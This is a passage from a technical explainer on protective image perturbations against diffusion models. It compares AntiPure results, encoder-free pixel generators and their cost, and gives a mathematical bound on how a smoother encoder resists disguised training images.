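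After 40 rounds of cleaning, DreamBooth portraits had an FID of 81.2 on one collection and 90.8 on another with AntiPure, compared with 78.8 and 90.3 with the best earlier protection. A higher FID means worse portraits and therefore stronger protection. The generated faces were also slightly less like the real people. AntiPure's advantage appears only after thorough cleaning. In a separate test with ten rounds, the earlier protection had an FID of 124.6 and AntiPure had 54.5.

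Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AntiPure doesn't stop someone from imitating a face, but they hope the flaws it causes in the imitation will help people recognise it as fake. The method also assumes full access to the cleaning model, which an image's owner wouldn't normally have, and the tests didn't include a retrained encoder.

### Generators without an encoder

Developers could also remove the encoder. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) ran the usual gradient attacks on latent and pixel models. The table shows the FID of edited pictures before and after an attack with a budget of 16.

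| Model | Works on | FID, clean input | FID, attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 226 |
| Diffusion Transformer (DiT) | Latents | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 86 |

The perturbations hardly affected the pixel models. Xue and Chen explain that these models have no encoder to enlarge the perturbation, so it reaches the denoiser at its original size. They also used DeepFloyd IF, a pixel model, to remove protective perturbations from pictures, so pixel models create the same conflict with image owners as robust encoders do.

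These models are old, and the attacks were designed for latent models, but AntiPure still disturbed a pixel model. *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (2026) cites *Pixel is not a barrier*, a 2025 paper by Shih, Peng and colleagues that presents an evasion attack for pixel models. Removing the encoder therefore removes one weak point but doesn't make a generator immune.

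#### What it costs today

Pixel models used to need too much computation to be practical for large pictures. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* attributes their return to better architectures and training targets, and describes HiDream-O1-Image as handling text prompts, editing and personalisation directly in pixels. In August 2026, *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* measured their remaining disadvantage by training two versions of Alibaba's Z-Image model that differed only in whether they predicted latents or pixels. With the same amount of computation and more than 20 billion training pairs, the pixel version learned more slowly and never caught up.

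The study's solution was to train a model on latents, then convert it to work in pixels. The converted models matched the originals overall on benchmarks and generated pictures 3.18 to 4.75 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from replacing the VAE's decoder, which took about 50 milliseconds for a 1,024 × 1,024 picture, with a small network that took 6 milliseconds. Larger image patches also reduce the denoiser's work. Speed is therefore no longer a reason to keep the autoencoder for someone who already has a good latent model.

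Conversion removes the encoder from the finished model, but the first stage of training still uses it, so poisoned or disguised images could still affect that stage. The converted model starts from the latent model's weights and learns partly from pictures the latent model generated. The study found that it can inherit flaws this way, such as malformed lettering, unless training also includes good real photographs. It might also inherit a backdoor or a hidden picture, although the study didn't test this.

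### What a smoother encoder would do to disguises

Artists might gain something from a smoother encoder, because it could make it harder to hide their work in training data behind other pictures. Let G be the distance between the latents of the base image and the hidden image, and suppose the disguise differs from the base by at most r. By the triangle inequality,

G ≤ ‖E(x_base) − E(x_disguise)‖ + ‖E(x_disguise) − E(x_hidden)‖.

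The first term on the right is at most Lr, so

‖E(x_disguise) − E(x_hidden)‖ ≥ G − Lr.

Suppose G = 20 and L = 2. If a disguise differs from its base by r = 3, its latent must be at least 20 − 2 × 3 = 14 away from the hidden latent. To reduce that distance to 1, the attacker would have to change the base by at least (20 − 1)/2 = 9.5. If L were 1, the minimum change would be 19, and the disguise would probably no longer look like the base.

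Robustness depends on the ratio G/L, so lowering L doesn't help if G falls in proportion. Dividing every latent by two, for example, would halve L, but it would also halve G and the distance at which a disguise works, so the attack would be no harder. SRL-VAE's α term is useful because it keeps the latents of clean pictures, and therefore G, roughly unchanged.

The bound also can't protect much against small hidden details. Applying the definition of L to the base and hidden images themselves gives

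G/L ≤ ‖x_base − x_hidden‖.

However smooth the encoder is, the bound never requires a larger change to the base image than the one that would turn it into the hidden image. If the two images differ only by a small letter, that change is already small. Smoothness should help most when the two images are very different, which is also when decoding the latent reveals a disguise most easily.

The bound needs an upper limit on L, and nobody knows a useful one for a large autoencoder. Attacks that move the latent about ten times as far as the pixels, on normalised scales, show only that L is at least ten in those units. SRL-VAE's training also covers only changes of up to 8 per colour value, while a disguise can change some pixels much more. Lee and colleagues cite the work on disguises but didn't test any on their encoder. The other studies of smoother autoencoders described above didn't test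 any either.
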